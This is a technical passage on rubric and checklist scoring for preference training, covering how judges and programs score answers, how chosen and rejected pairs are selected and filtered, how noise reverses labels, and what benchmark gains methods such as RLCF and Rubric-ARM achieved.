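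Averaging gives the program's score only half the weight, even for a word count, which a program can check with certainty. B still gets 35 points for length even though it broke the limit. If the program alone decided the length score, A would lead B by 94.1 to 71.3 instead of 89.1 to 80.0. But including the judge's score offers some protection against bad code. In one of RLCF's real examples, the user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish, and a program checked whether the answer was in Spanish. The program gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several scripts, while the judge gave the jumble 0.

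ReVeR's judge decides which criteria need code, then writes and runs it during scoring. The larger model that produced its training examples ran a program in 59% of its judgements, and 29% of those programs crashed or timed out. That model had only one attempt, but the trained judge can make up to three program calls, so it can try to fix an error. If it still lacks enough evidence that an answer meets a requirement, it is instructed to count the requirement as unmet.

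A model and a program can also divide the work on a single criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads an answer to a question about an image and finds the relevant value, such as a time or an option letter. Code then compares this value with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake.

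Liu and Wang report a real case of the mistake in the email example, involving the user who wanted a college recommendation with at least 15 uses of the letter p. Answer A has 16 and answer B has 13, and neither names a college. Rubric-ARM's judge, which read the answers side by side, preferred B in all six runs, three in each order. When A came first, it wrote that only B met the letter requirement. When B came first, it wrote that both fell short but B came closer. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and preferred A in all six runs. Both systems had nearly the same criterion about the letter p, so a better checklist would not have corrected the count.

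### Scoring answers separately or side by side

Rubric-ARM uses a pairwise judge, which compares two answers, while RLCF and ReVeR use pointwise judges, which score each answer separately. RLCF samples two answers per instruction, so its judge gives two scores per criterion. A pairwise judge would need no more calls than that. It would make one comparison per criterion, or two if it compared the answers in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

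The number of judge calls grows quickly with the number of answers, especially in pairwise judging. With $G$ answers, $K$ criteria and one criterion per call, pointwise judging takes $GK$ calls and pairwise judging takes $K\,G(G-1)/2$. For eight answers and four criteria, that is 32 calls against 112, or 8 against 28 if each call covers all the criteria.

Comparisons must also be converted into scores. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer 1 for each win on a criterion, 1/2 for each tie and 0 for each loss, then divides the total by the number of opponents. On the word limit, emails A and C should both beat B and tie with each other, which gives them 0.75 each and leaves B with 0. Each score depends on the other answers in the comparison, so if all eight answers are bad, the least bad can still score 1.

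Comparing answers separately on each criterion may give developers a more informative signal. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with online reinforcement learning, using rewards from these comparisons, and it averaged 63.0 out of 100 on four tests of open-ended writing and conversation. The average was 62.2 when the judge compared two answers on every criterion in one call, and 57.9 when the same method started from pointwise scores. However, the model that supplied the rewards also graded the tests, so some of the improvement may reflect a closer fit to that model's preferences.

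Much of the apparent advantage of pairwise judging may come from avoiding ties. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite apply them. On IFBench pairs, the judge picked the better answer 66.2% of the time when it compared the two answers and 33.6% when it scored them separately. Random guessing would get 50%, so the lower figure probably reflects many ties counted as errors. With the smaller Qwen3-8B in both roles, the figures were much closer, at 55.6% and 50.2%.

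Pointwise scores are easier to reuse. Once a judge has scored eight answers, a developer can compare any two without another call, and the order of the answers can't affect the result. Pointwise judging can also be fast. Rubric-ARROW took 28 seconds to process 100 examples, while OpenRubrics' pairwise system, which uses a model of the same size, took 105.

### Penalties, hard rules and essential criteria

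In a weighted average, a high score on one criterion can make up for failure on another. Email C proposes no new day, which is half of what the user wanted, and still scores 66.7. Developers can make failures count for more in several ways.

They can add negative criteria, which describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use yes/no verdicts $g_k$, where 1 means that the description fits the answer, and divide by the total absolute weight:

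$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer earns points for having good qualities and for avoiding faults. Suppose we add a criterion to the email checklist, with a weight of −80, for inventing an excuse the user never gave. An email that meets the four original criteria but invents an excuse gets 320/400, or 0.80. A rude, rambling email that meets none of those four criteria still gets 80/400, or 0.20, if it doesn't invent an excuse.

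Autorubric instead subtracts the penalties from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The two emails then score 0.75 (240/320) and 0. If $S$ is the points earned minus the penalties, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the total positive and negative weights without their signs, Mahmoud and colleagues' score is $(S + W_-)/(W_+ + W_-)$ and Autorubric's is $S/W_+$ before the cut-off. Both rise with $S$, so they rank answers in the same order. The cut-off changes this only for very poor answers, because all those with a negative $S$ score 0.

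When the judge can't determine whether an answer meets a criterion, Autorubric lets it report that and lets the developer decide how to score the criterion. If an email meets the first three criteria but the judge can't assess its politeness, leaving out that criterion gives a perfect score of 270/270. Counting it as a failure gives 270/320, or 0.84.

ReVeR's scoring rule prevents graded qualities from making up for a broken requirement. The judge gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle, or graded quality, a whole number from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $h$ hard rules and its principles average $\bar{p}$, its score is

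$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}.$$

Dividing by 101 instead of 100 keeps the second part of the score below 1 even when every principle gets full marks. An answer that meets more hard rules therefore always scores higher, and the principles matter only when two answers meet the same number of them.

If politeness is the only principle in the email example and the other three criteria are hard rules, A meets all three rules and scores 90 for politeness, for a total of 3 + 90/101, or 3.89. B breaks the word limit and gets 2.94, and C proposes no day and gets 2.84. In the college case, both answers failed the hard rule that required a named college. Answer A met the other three hard rules and scored 10 on the single principle, for a total of 3.10. Answer B met two of those rules and scored 0, for a total of 2.00.

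This rule has no weights, so all hard rules count equally. An email that accepts the meeting is penalised as much as one that runs to 81 words. B and C each break one hard rule, so the judge chooses between them on politeness, although many users would mind a missing day more than a few extra words. The principles are also a fairly weak tie-breaker. In Liu and Wang's tests, 41% to 42% of pairs tied on the hard rules, and judging those ties on the principles picked the better answer only 58% to 59% of the time.

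Yu and colleagues keep the weights but make some criteria essential. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Additional criteria count only if the answer passes this test. If declining, naming a day and keeping to the word limit were all essential, emails B and C would both get 0. Politeness could no longer compensate for either email's failure, but the scores would also no longer distinguish the two emails.

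## How do scores become chosen and rejected answers?

The judge and the word-counting program scored email A 89.1, B 80.0 and C 66.7. DPO needs pairs, and the three emails make three: A over B, A over C and B over C. Developers usually sample several answers to an instruction, score them, select a pair, drop it if it fails certain filters, and otherwise label the higher-scoring answer as chosen.

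### Sampling the answers

The answers can come from the policy or from a pool of other models. RLCF samples both answers from the policy at a temperature of 1.3. At temperatures above 1, a model picks unlikely words more often than its own probabilities imply. This presumably helps because two ordinary samples from one model can be nearly the same.

Other developers sample more answers. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of open Japanese models, samples four answers from the model that is about to be trained. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called rDPO, which samples 32 answers from a model that answers questions about images. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of open Swiss models called Apertus 1.5, uses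 a pool of 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, each of which answers every instruction once.

Rejecting the policy's own answers corrects mistakes it actually makes. But if all its answers are poor, the chosen one is poor too. A pool can supply more variety and better answers than the policy could write, but its worst answers may contain mistakes the policy would never make.

Xu and colleagues tried both sources of answers on their 8-billion-parameter model. Training on fixed pairs from the pool barely changed its IFEval score, from 80.2 to 80.0, but raised its score on Multi-IF, a multilingual, multi-turn test, from 74.0 to 77.2. In another run, the policy wrote eight fresh answers to each instruction during training, and the best and worst formed a pair. That run reached 86.1 on IFEval and 81.4 on Multi-IF. The source of the answers may explain only part of this difference, because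 the second run also used a different judge and updated the pairs as the policy changed. On the 70-billion-parameter model, training on fresh answers alone led to short, brittle responses, so the developers trained it on pairs from the pool first.

### Selecting and filtering pairs

An older rule, from UltraFeedback, marks the highest-scoring of four answers as chosen and picks the rejected answer at random from the other three (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026). The Tülu 3 models (2024) used this pipeline. Many newer methods reject the lowest-scoring answer instead, or add conditions that a pair must meet.

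| Recipe | Answers per instruction | Score | Pair | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | four, from a pool | average of four qualities | best against a random lower answer | none in the basic rule |
| RLCF (July 2025) | two, from the policy | weighted checklist | higher against lower | the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any one criterion |
| rDPO (April 2026) | 32, from the policy | weighted rubric | up to four pairs with the largest margins | quality of both answers, minimum margin, limited reuse |
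| LLM-jp-4 (October 2026) | four, from the policy | one score from 1 to 10 | best against worst | top score above 6, margin of at least 2, length ratio of at most 1.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | 24, from a pool | average of four qualities | best against worst | maximum length of 3,600 tokens |

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues rank pairs of answers by their largest score gap on any single criterion. They drop the lowest 60% because, they explain, answers of similar quality give little useful signal. This leaves about 52,000 pairs from 130,000 instructions. In each remaining pair, the answer with the higher weighted average score is chosen and the other is rejected.

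rDPO has the most detailed selection rules. The judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the developers take the median of three judgements. They multiply it by a weight from 1 to 3 and add up the results. Five rules then select the pairs:

1. The chosen answer must get full marks on the essential criteria, with at most one partial mark. It must not repeat itself in a loop or mix languages.
2. The rejected answer must fail at least one essential criterion, or only partly meet at least two.
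3. The chosen answer must lead by a minimum margin, which Yu and colleagues set at 5 points in their comparison of selection rules.
4. Of the remaining pairs for an instruction, they keep the four with the largest margins.
5. No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

The fifth rule matters because 32 answers make 496 possible pairs, and the largest margins will often involve the same best and worst answers. Without this rule, the trained model's average on the developers' own test fell from 61.01 to 59.34. Without the conditions on essential criteria, it fell to 58.36.

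LLM-jp-4's judge gives each answer a single helpfulness score rather than using a checklist. If several answers tie for worst, the developers can keep two pairs. For safety instructions, which the judge scores from 1 to 5, they require a top score above 3 and a margin of at least 1. The same filters would work on checklist scores.

Apertus has no minimum margin and hardly needs one, because its 245,898 pairs have an average margin of 3.77 out of a possible 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. Almost 87% of the chosen answers scored at least 4.9, and about 97% of the rejected ones scored below 2. Three small models wrote 73% of the rejected answers. Models from the Qwen family wrote 76% of the chosen ones, and the judge was also a Qwen model.

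### Which emails would each rule keep?

| Rule | Pairs from emails A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Best against a random lower answer | A over B or A over C, with equal probability |
| Best against worst | A over C |
| RLCF | B over C first, then A over C, then A over B |
| LLM-jp-4 | A over C, if their lengths are similar enough |
| rDPO | none |

RLCF would sample only two emails, so it would have just one of these pairs. B over C is the most likely to survive its filter because it has the largest gap on a single criterion. B leads C by 85 points on naming another day, while A leads C by 80 on the same criterion and A leads B by 45 on length. But A over C has a larger overall margin, 22.3 points compared with 13.3 for B over C. Training on B over C would also teach the model to prefer an email that breaks the word limit over one that keeps to it.

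The RLCF filter ignores the weight of the criterion with the largest gap, and as described it doesn't require that gap to favour the chosen answer. Suppose one email leads another by 60 points on politeness but trails by 12 on each of the other three criteria, and so loses overall by 0.75 points. Its 60-point gap would rank this pair above the pair A over B, and DPO would then train the model away from the much politer email. A long checklist also gives a pair more chances of a large gap, so the filter probably favours instructions with many criteria.

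Under LLM-jp-4's rule, suppose the judge gives emails A, B and C whole-number scores of 9, 8 and 7. Only A and C differ by the required margin of 2. But if A has 75 words and C has 45, their length ratio is 1.67 and the pair fails the length filter. This filter is meant to reduce length bias, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer an answer merely for being longer. But C may be short because it never proposes another day, in which case the filter removes a pair that illustrates that omission.

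rDPO's result depends on how heavily its rubric weights each criterion. If declining and naming a day have weight 3, length 2 and politeness 1, and the judge gives only full marks or zero, then A scores 9, B 7 and C 6. A qualifies as chosen, and B and C each fail an essential criterion, so both qualify as rejected. But A's leads of 2 and 3 points fall short of the minimum of 5. The total isn't divided by the sum of the weights, which makes that minimum much harder to reach with a short rubric. rDPO would exclude B over C even with no minimum margin, because B is not good enough to be a chosen answer.

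Filters also change the mix of instructions in the training data. For one mathematics source, the LLM-jp-4 data for the smaller model has 5,000 pairs with low reasoning effort but only 874 with high effort. This is probably because longer reasoning more often produces four equally good solutions, which leaves no margin between their scores. Apertus lost few pairs overall when its developers removed long examples and instructions that overlapped with their tests. But its two sources of instructions with precise requirements, the kind that checklists suit best, lost 12% to 19% of their pairs.

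### Why a clear difference helps

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that better answers and a better judge did not guarantee better training data. The developers changed the judge in the UltraFeedback pipeline from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models that generated the answers. The new pairs brought no gain over an older preference dataset and even made the trained model worse. The developers suspected that most models in the new pool were so capable that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed.

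They then lowered the quality of the rejected answers by requiring every set to include answers from weaker models and using the worst answer in each set as the rejected one. They found these changes critical to the quality of the data. In part of the data, they also limited the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens, because preference pipelines often encourage long-winded answers.

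The final dataset combined about 125,000 judged pairs with as many that needed no judge. For the unjudged pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which has about one-fiftieth as many parameters. Such pairs may carry unwanted traits, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) links them to more sycophantic agreement than the judged pairs.

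The unjudged pairs rely on the idea that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests this by training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs from weak models. With chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Tülu model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official version, which was trained on much better chosen answers. In another run, chosen answers from a small Llama model raised the Tülu model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 5.5 points, although the Llama model was worse at the test than the Tülu model.

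Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules more directly. They kept the instructions, the pool of 30 models and the starting model the same, and changed only how they picked the pairs. The table shows the change in percentage points after training. The average covers GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA (which tests for common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2 (in which a judge compares a model's answers with another model's). The last column is for separate reward models trained on the same pairs.

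| Selection rule | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +2.8 | +7.7 | +27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other | +3.6 | −0.1 | +7.2 | +28.7 |
| Two answers predicted to be strong | +2.3 | +3.4 | +3.7 | +22.4 |
| Best against worst | +11.1 | −1.6 | +28.9 | +31.8 |
| Large Qwen3 model against small one | +13.7 | +4.7 | +31.6 | +10.0 |
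| Predicted high against predicted low (DRTS) | +12.7 | +5.0 | +25.9 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +2.5 | +28.1 | +33.9 |

Pairs of two strong answers did worse on average than random pairs, while the four rules for choosing pairs with a wide gap between the answers did much better. Xu and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that the rule they use for Apertus, pairing the best answer with the worst, is the strongest. That rule averaged higher than the random and UltraFeedback rules, but three other rules in the table averaged higher still.

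Pairing the best answer with the worst also requires the judge to score all 30 answers. DRTS and DeltaUCB instead use a small reward model to predict each answer's score and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. DRTS draws a plausible score for each answer and pairs the highest with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose score gap would be largest under optimistic assumptions. With either method, the judge scores only two answers. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

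Pairing the best answer with the worst helped mostly on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. On IFEval, which is closest to what a checklist measures, it lowered the model's score by 1.6 points, while random pairs raised it by 2.8. A wide gap in general quality between the chosen and rejected answers apparently does little to teach a model to follow precise instructions.

### The case for close pairs

A pair of similar answers can isolate one requirement. Emails A and B differ by at most 5 points on three of the four criteria, and by 45 on length. To tell them apart, the policy has to learn something about the word limit. The best and worst answers from 24 very different models may also differ in grammar, accuracy, tone and layout, so DPO can separate them without the policy learning anything about a word limit.

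Close pairs may also stay useful for longer. DPO multiplies its push on a pair by

$$\sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_l) - \beta \log \rho(y_w)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio from the DPO loss. At the start of training this factor is one half for every pair, whatever its margin. Once the policy separates the two answers so that the expression in brackets is −2, the factor falls to 0.12. If the policy quickly learns to avoid an obviously bad answer, that pair soon contributes little, while a harder pair still has something to teach.

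The experiments give this argument only limited support. Reward models trained on random pairs, many of them presumably fairly close, did almost as well as those trained on best-against-worst pairs. Reward models trained on pairs from one large and one small Qwen3 model did far worse, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Random pairs also did better relative to the other rules when the researchers replaced DPO with two alternative training methods, IPO and SimPO, but only with large datasets. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also reports disappointing results with pairs from a strong and a weak model, even for the model that the instructions were designed for.

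Yu and colleagues compared ways of selecting pairs by margin within rDPO. Pairs with the largest margins gave an average score of 61.01, random pairs gave 60.76, and pairs with the smallest margins gave 59.96. The largest margins beat random selection by only 0.25 points. Every pair had a margin of at least 5, so none was very close by the standards of the email example.

Together, these results suggest that the two answers should really differ, but not that the largest available difference is best. A reasonable compromise for checklist data would be to keep some close pairs that differ on one important criterion, provided the judge can tell which answer is better.

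### How often does noise reverse a label?

Close pairs are the easiest to mislabel. Suppose answer A truly deserves $d$ more points than answer B, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The observed gap is $d + e_A - e_B$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the errors. The variances of independent errors add up, so the difference between the errors has variance $2s^2$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. The label is wrong when this difference is negative and larger in size than $d$:

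$$P(\text{reversed}) = P(e_A - e_B < -d) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. We treat the email scores as the true ones and assume that one overall score has a standard deviation of 15. Averaging 25 independent scores divides this standard deviation by 5, to 3.

| Pair | True gap | One score, $s = 15$ | Average of 25, $s = 3$ |
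|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9.1 | 33% | 1.6% |
| B over C | 13.3 | 27% | 0.09% |
| A over C | 22.3 | 15% | almost 0 |

These numbers are assumed, not measured from RLCF's judge. They show why wide margins are preferable when each answer has only one noisy score, and why averaging several scores makes close pairs safer to keep.

Scoring several criteria also reduces noise if their errors are independent. Suppose the standard deviation of 15 applies to each criterion instead of the total. With weights of 100, 90, 80 and 50, the standard deviation of the weighted average is

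$$15 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{100^2 + 90^2 + 80^2 + 50^2}}{320} \approx 7.7.$$

The chance of reversing A and B is then 20% instead of 33%, even with one score per criterion. But if the judge's general impression of an email affects all four scores, their errors are correlated and the benefit shrinks.

Developers never see the true gap between answers, and a large observed gap can be partly luck. If the scores of four equally good answers have a standard deviation of 15, the highest and lowest will differ by about 31 points on average. Averaging 25 scores for each answer reduces the expected gap to about 6. For the same reason, a minimum margin offers less protection when the developer has already picked the highest and lowest scores. If a judge's scores on a scale from 1 to 10 had a standard deviation of 1, then, ignoring rounding, about half of all sets of four equally good answers would pass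 a minimum margin of 2.

When all the samples share an error, averaging can make a wrong label more likely. Suppose the judge overrates longer emails and consistently gives B 12 points too many, so that B appears to lead A by 2.9 points on average. The label is wrong 55% of the time with one score per email and 75% of the time with 25, because averaging removes the random errors that sometimes cancelled the bias.

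### What does a single label leave out?

For two emails and four criteria, RLCF's judge produces 200 scores, and a program adds two word-limit results. From these results, DPO receives only which email won, not by how much or on which criteria.

B scored 5 points higher than A on both politeness and naming another day, but because B was rejected, DPO makes its polite phrases and clear proposal less likely too. Such side effects may cancel out over many pairs, but not if politer emails also tend to be longer. In that case, training on the word limit could make the model more curt, even though the checklist rewards politeness.

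The label also depends on the other answer in the pair. Email B is rejected when paired with A but chosen when paired with C, and the second pair gives the policy no signal that B is too long. If both pairs are in the training data, their effects on B's probability partly cancel. rDPO's first rule avoids this by never using B as a chosen answer, but it leaves some instructions with no pairs.

Reducing several scores to one label loses more information when the criteria are more different. In Apertus, the scores for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92, so averaging them loses little because they measured nearly the same thing. Xu and colleagues later used only helpfulness when they trained on fresh answers. A checklist that separates a word limit from politeness covers more distinct qualities, so reducing it to one label discards more.

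Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in rDPO, where the criteria help to build the pairs but the scores on individual criteria are not used directly in training. Developers can still keep those scores for later use. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues released the pool of about 6.2 million scored answers along with the finished pairs, so others can apply a different selection rule without repeating the judging.

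## Does training on these pairs produce better models?

Training on these pairs usually produces better models, but the gains are modest and most of the evidence comes from tests of how well small models follow instructions. The most complete experiment is in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, where Viswanathan and colleagues trained copies of one model on pairs from different sources and compared the results.

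### RLCF against other sources of labels

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Viswanathan and colleagues took their instructions from WildChat, leaving out conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. They then trained one copy of the model with DPO for each of five sources of labels:

- RLCF's checklist scores
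- Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion parameters
- ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters
- UltraFeedback's four qualities, which RLCF's judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored from 1 to 5
- the same judge without a checklist, using nearly the same prompt as RLCF to give each whole answer 25 scores from 0 to 100

Another copy was trained without pairs to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. In the table, the FollowBench column gives the share of answers that meet every constraint. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval columns give win rates against GPT-4 on more general requests.

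| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Imitating the larger model | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Pairs from Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Pairs from ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Pairs from four qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
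| Pairs from the judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Pairs from RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF is the only method that improved on the starting model in every column. Its largest gain was 6 points on InFoBench, nearly all of it on the harder instructions, where the score rose from 76.0 to 84.0. Xu and colleagues, who developed Rubric-ARM, found a similar overall gain when they ran the released RLCF model themselves, though they measured lower scores both before training (76.0) and after (81.5). However, ArmoRM's pairs produced most of the same gain without any checklist. RLCF's lead over ArmoRM is 0.6 points, or about 14 of InFoBench's 2,250 questions.

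The evidence for checklists is stronger on FollowBench, because pairs from both reward models lowered the score there. RLCF beat the starting model by 1.2 points at the easiest level and by 7.4 at the hardest, where the share of fully correct answers rose from 54.4% to 61.8%. The table's figure of 72.6 for the four qualities is doubtful, because the scores for the five levels average 70.1 and three of them are identical to those of the judge without a checklist.

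The 1.3-point gain on IFEval could easily be noise. The gain is an average across four versions of the score, and on the strictest, which requires an answer to meet every constraint exactly, RLCF raised the model's score only from 72.5 to 72.6. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their models varied moderately on this test.

On general requests, Skywork beat RLCF by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. Adjusting AlpacaEval for answer length narrows the first gap to 4.4 points but also reduces RLCF's gain over the starting model to 0.9. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because checklists gave better results than these reward models for instructions with explicit constraints but not for conversation in general.

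InFoBench, IFEval and FollowBench favour checklist-based training to some extent, because they check answers against specific requirements, much like the checks used to choose RLCF's training pairs. A model could improve on them without writing answers that users like better. RLCF's gains of 3.3 points on Arena-Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval are smaller but less open to this objection.

None of the five tests measures safety. On pairs of answers about safety, the better answer received the higher checklist score 71.4% of the time, compared with over 90% for both reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues do not present RLCF as a replacement for safety training.

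### Is it the checklist, the judge or the filter?

RLCF's judge has about ten times as many parameters as the policy, so the policy might have benefited just from a stronger model's knowledge. The copy trained by imitation tests this most directly, and it got worse on everything except AlpacaEval. Training on pairs from the same large judge without a checklist lowered all five scores, so a large judge was not enough to improve the policy.

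On FollowBench, training on pairs from the judge without a checklist gave a score of 70.3. Adding the checklist raised this to 73.8, and adding the checking programs raised it to 75.3. The checklist thus accounts for roughly 3.5 points of the 5-point gain, and the programs for 1.5. But some of the 3.5 points may come from averaging more scores, because RLCF collects 25 scores per criterion, while the judge without a checklist gave 25 in total. A fairer control would give that judge as many scores per answer as RLCF uses.

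Scoring the four qualities separately tests whether splitting the judgement into parts is enough to improve the model. It raised the InFoBench score by 1.9 points, compared with 6.0 for checklists, which suggests that criteria written for the specific instruction help. This comparison is also confounded, because the judge used a coarser scale for the four qualities and the researchers changed one of the training settings.

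For the request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both the correct translation and the jumble of fragments, while Skywork scored them 25.5 points apart. But Skywork also scored two good sentences containing the word "dense" 25.1 points apart, while RLCF's judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. A filter that selects pairs with large score gaps would treat Skywork's two pairs as about equally informative, although only the first contains a bad answer.

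Filtering alone can't explain RLCF's advantage, because Viswanathan and colleagues also kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest score gaps when they used the reward models. RLCF selects pairs by the largest gap on a single criterion, but selecting by the gap in total score worked about as well when they dropped 20% or 40% of the pairs. When they dropped 90%, performance fell sharply on both FollowBench and InFoBench under either rule. They take this as a sign that training benefits from some harder pairs, although such a small dataset could also do worse because it has too few examples.

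### Which parts of RLCF matter?

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained models on pairs scored only by programs and on pairs scored only by the judge. The table breaks down the FollowBench results by constraint type.

| Scoring | Average | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
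| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

Combining programs with the judge gives the best average score, but the results by constraint type are odd. Programs are best at checking format, yet adding them to the judge lowered the format score from 68.7 to 64.0. The combination's whole advantage comes from content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation when predicting an interest rate decision. Programs can rarely check these constraints, and neither programs nor the judge alone improved the score on them.

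Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach a model to attend to the full instruction. They may be right, but the sample is small. Every content score in the table is a multiple of 0.8, so the test probably had 125 instructions, and the rise from 60.0 to 66.4 amounts to eight more correct answers.

How the checklist was written also affected results on some tests. Training on pairs from direct checklists, which a model writes from the instruction alone, gave a score of 84.3 on InFoBench, slightly above the 84.1 from candidate-based checklists. On FollowBench, direct checklists gave 72.8 and candidate-based ones 75.3. On IFEval, direct checklists left the model worse than before training, with a reported average of 76.9, though the four scores behind that figure average 75.8. Viswanathan and colleagues call candidate-based checklists crucial to making RLCF work. Their results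 support this for FollowBench and perhaps IFEval, but direct checklists were enough to produce the whole gain on InFoBench.

### Other starting models

RLCF was less successful with Qwen2.5-7B, the version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The main alternative for this model was supervised training on the answers in WildChat.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
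|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.7 | 74.8 | 38.8 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| Supervised | 43.1 | 79.5 | 55.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| RLCF | 46.2 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 19.4 | 11.2 |
| RLCF without programs | – | – | 55.3 | 23.1 | 11.0 |

Supervised training beat RLCF by 4.1 points on FollowBench but did much worse on Arena-Hard, where RLCF left the score almost unchanged. Removing the programs improved results on both tests, although it had lowered the instruction-tuned model's FollowBench score. This is possibly because an untuned model often writes two poor answers, and a program may reward one of them for a minor formatting detail. Developers normally do supervised training before preference training, so the results for the instruction-tuned model are the more useful guide.

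The NeurIPS version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds that RLCF improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. These models were trained off-policy, on answers they had not generated, so the method doesn't depend on a Qwen policy or on fresh answers from the model being trained. But all the policies have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models that already follow most instructions may have less to gain.

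### Smaller judges and newer rubrics

Later studies trained the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs from much smaller judges. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues used Rubric-RM, a rubric writer and a judge, each with 8 billion parameters, that they had trained on their own data. Xu and colleagues then compared Rubric-RM with their Rubric-ARM and with RLCF. On InFoBench, the model trained with Rubric-RM scored 83.0, the one trained with Rubric-ARM scored 83.7, and the released RLCF model scored 81.5. On WildBench, a set of tasks from real users, the starting model scored 48.7. Training raised the score to 53.6 with Rubric-RM, 53.7 with Rubric-ARM and 50.5 with RLCF.

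Rubric-ARM also benefited more than RLCF from repeated training, in which the updated policy writes new answers and the judge labels new pairs. Its WildBench score rose to 55.7, while RLCF's fell to 49.7. On IFBench, Xu and colleagues report 28.2 for both the starting model and the RLCF model, which would mean one round of RLCF brought no gain. Repeated rounds raised RLCF to 32.0 and Rubric-ARM to 35.4.

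Some of these comparisons are less direct than they look, because both studies copied many of their baseline scores from Viswanathan and colleagues and ran only some of the models themselves. On the style-controlled version of Arena-Hard, Rubric-ARM's pairs appear to raise the policy from 42.8 to 59.5, but the 42.8 is a copied score. Liu and Wang tested the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, themselves. It scored 53.1, and training on Rubric-ARM's pairs raised that only to 53.4. They used different training instructions, which may explain the smaller gain. But the two scores for the starting model differ by about 10 points, which is more than most of the improvements in this literature.

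Gains were smaller on medical questions. Liu and colleagues sampled four answers to each HealthBench question and trained the policy on pairs labelled by different judges. The model scored 21.6 on HealthBench before this training. It scored 22.5 after training on pairs from ArmoRM, 22.7 with pairs from RM-R1 (a reward model that reasons before it decides), and 23.8 with pairs from a medical version of Rubric-RM. The training questions came from the test itself, so even these gains may overstate how much the model would improve on new questions. The comparison between judges is fairer, since all the pairs came from those same questions.

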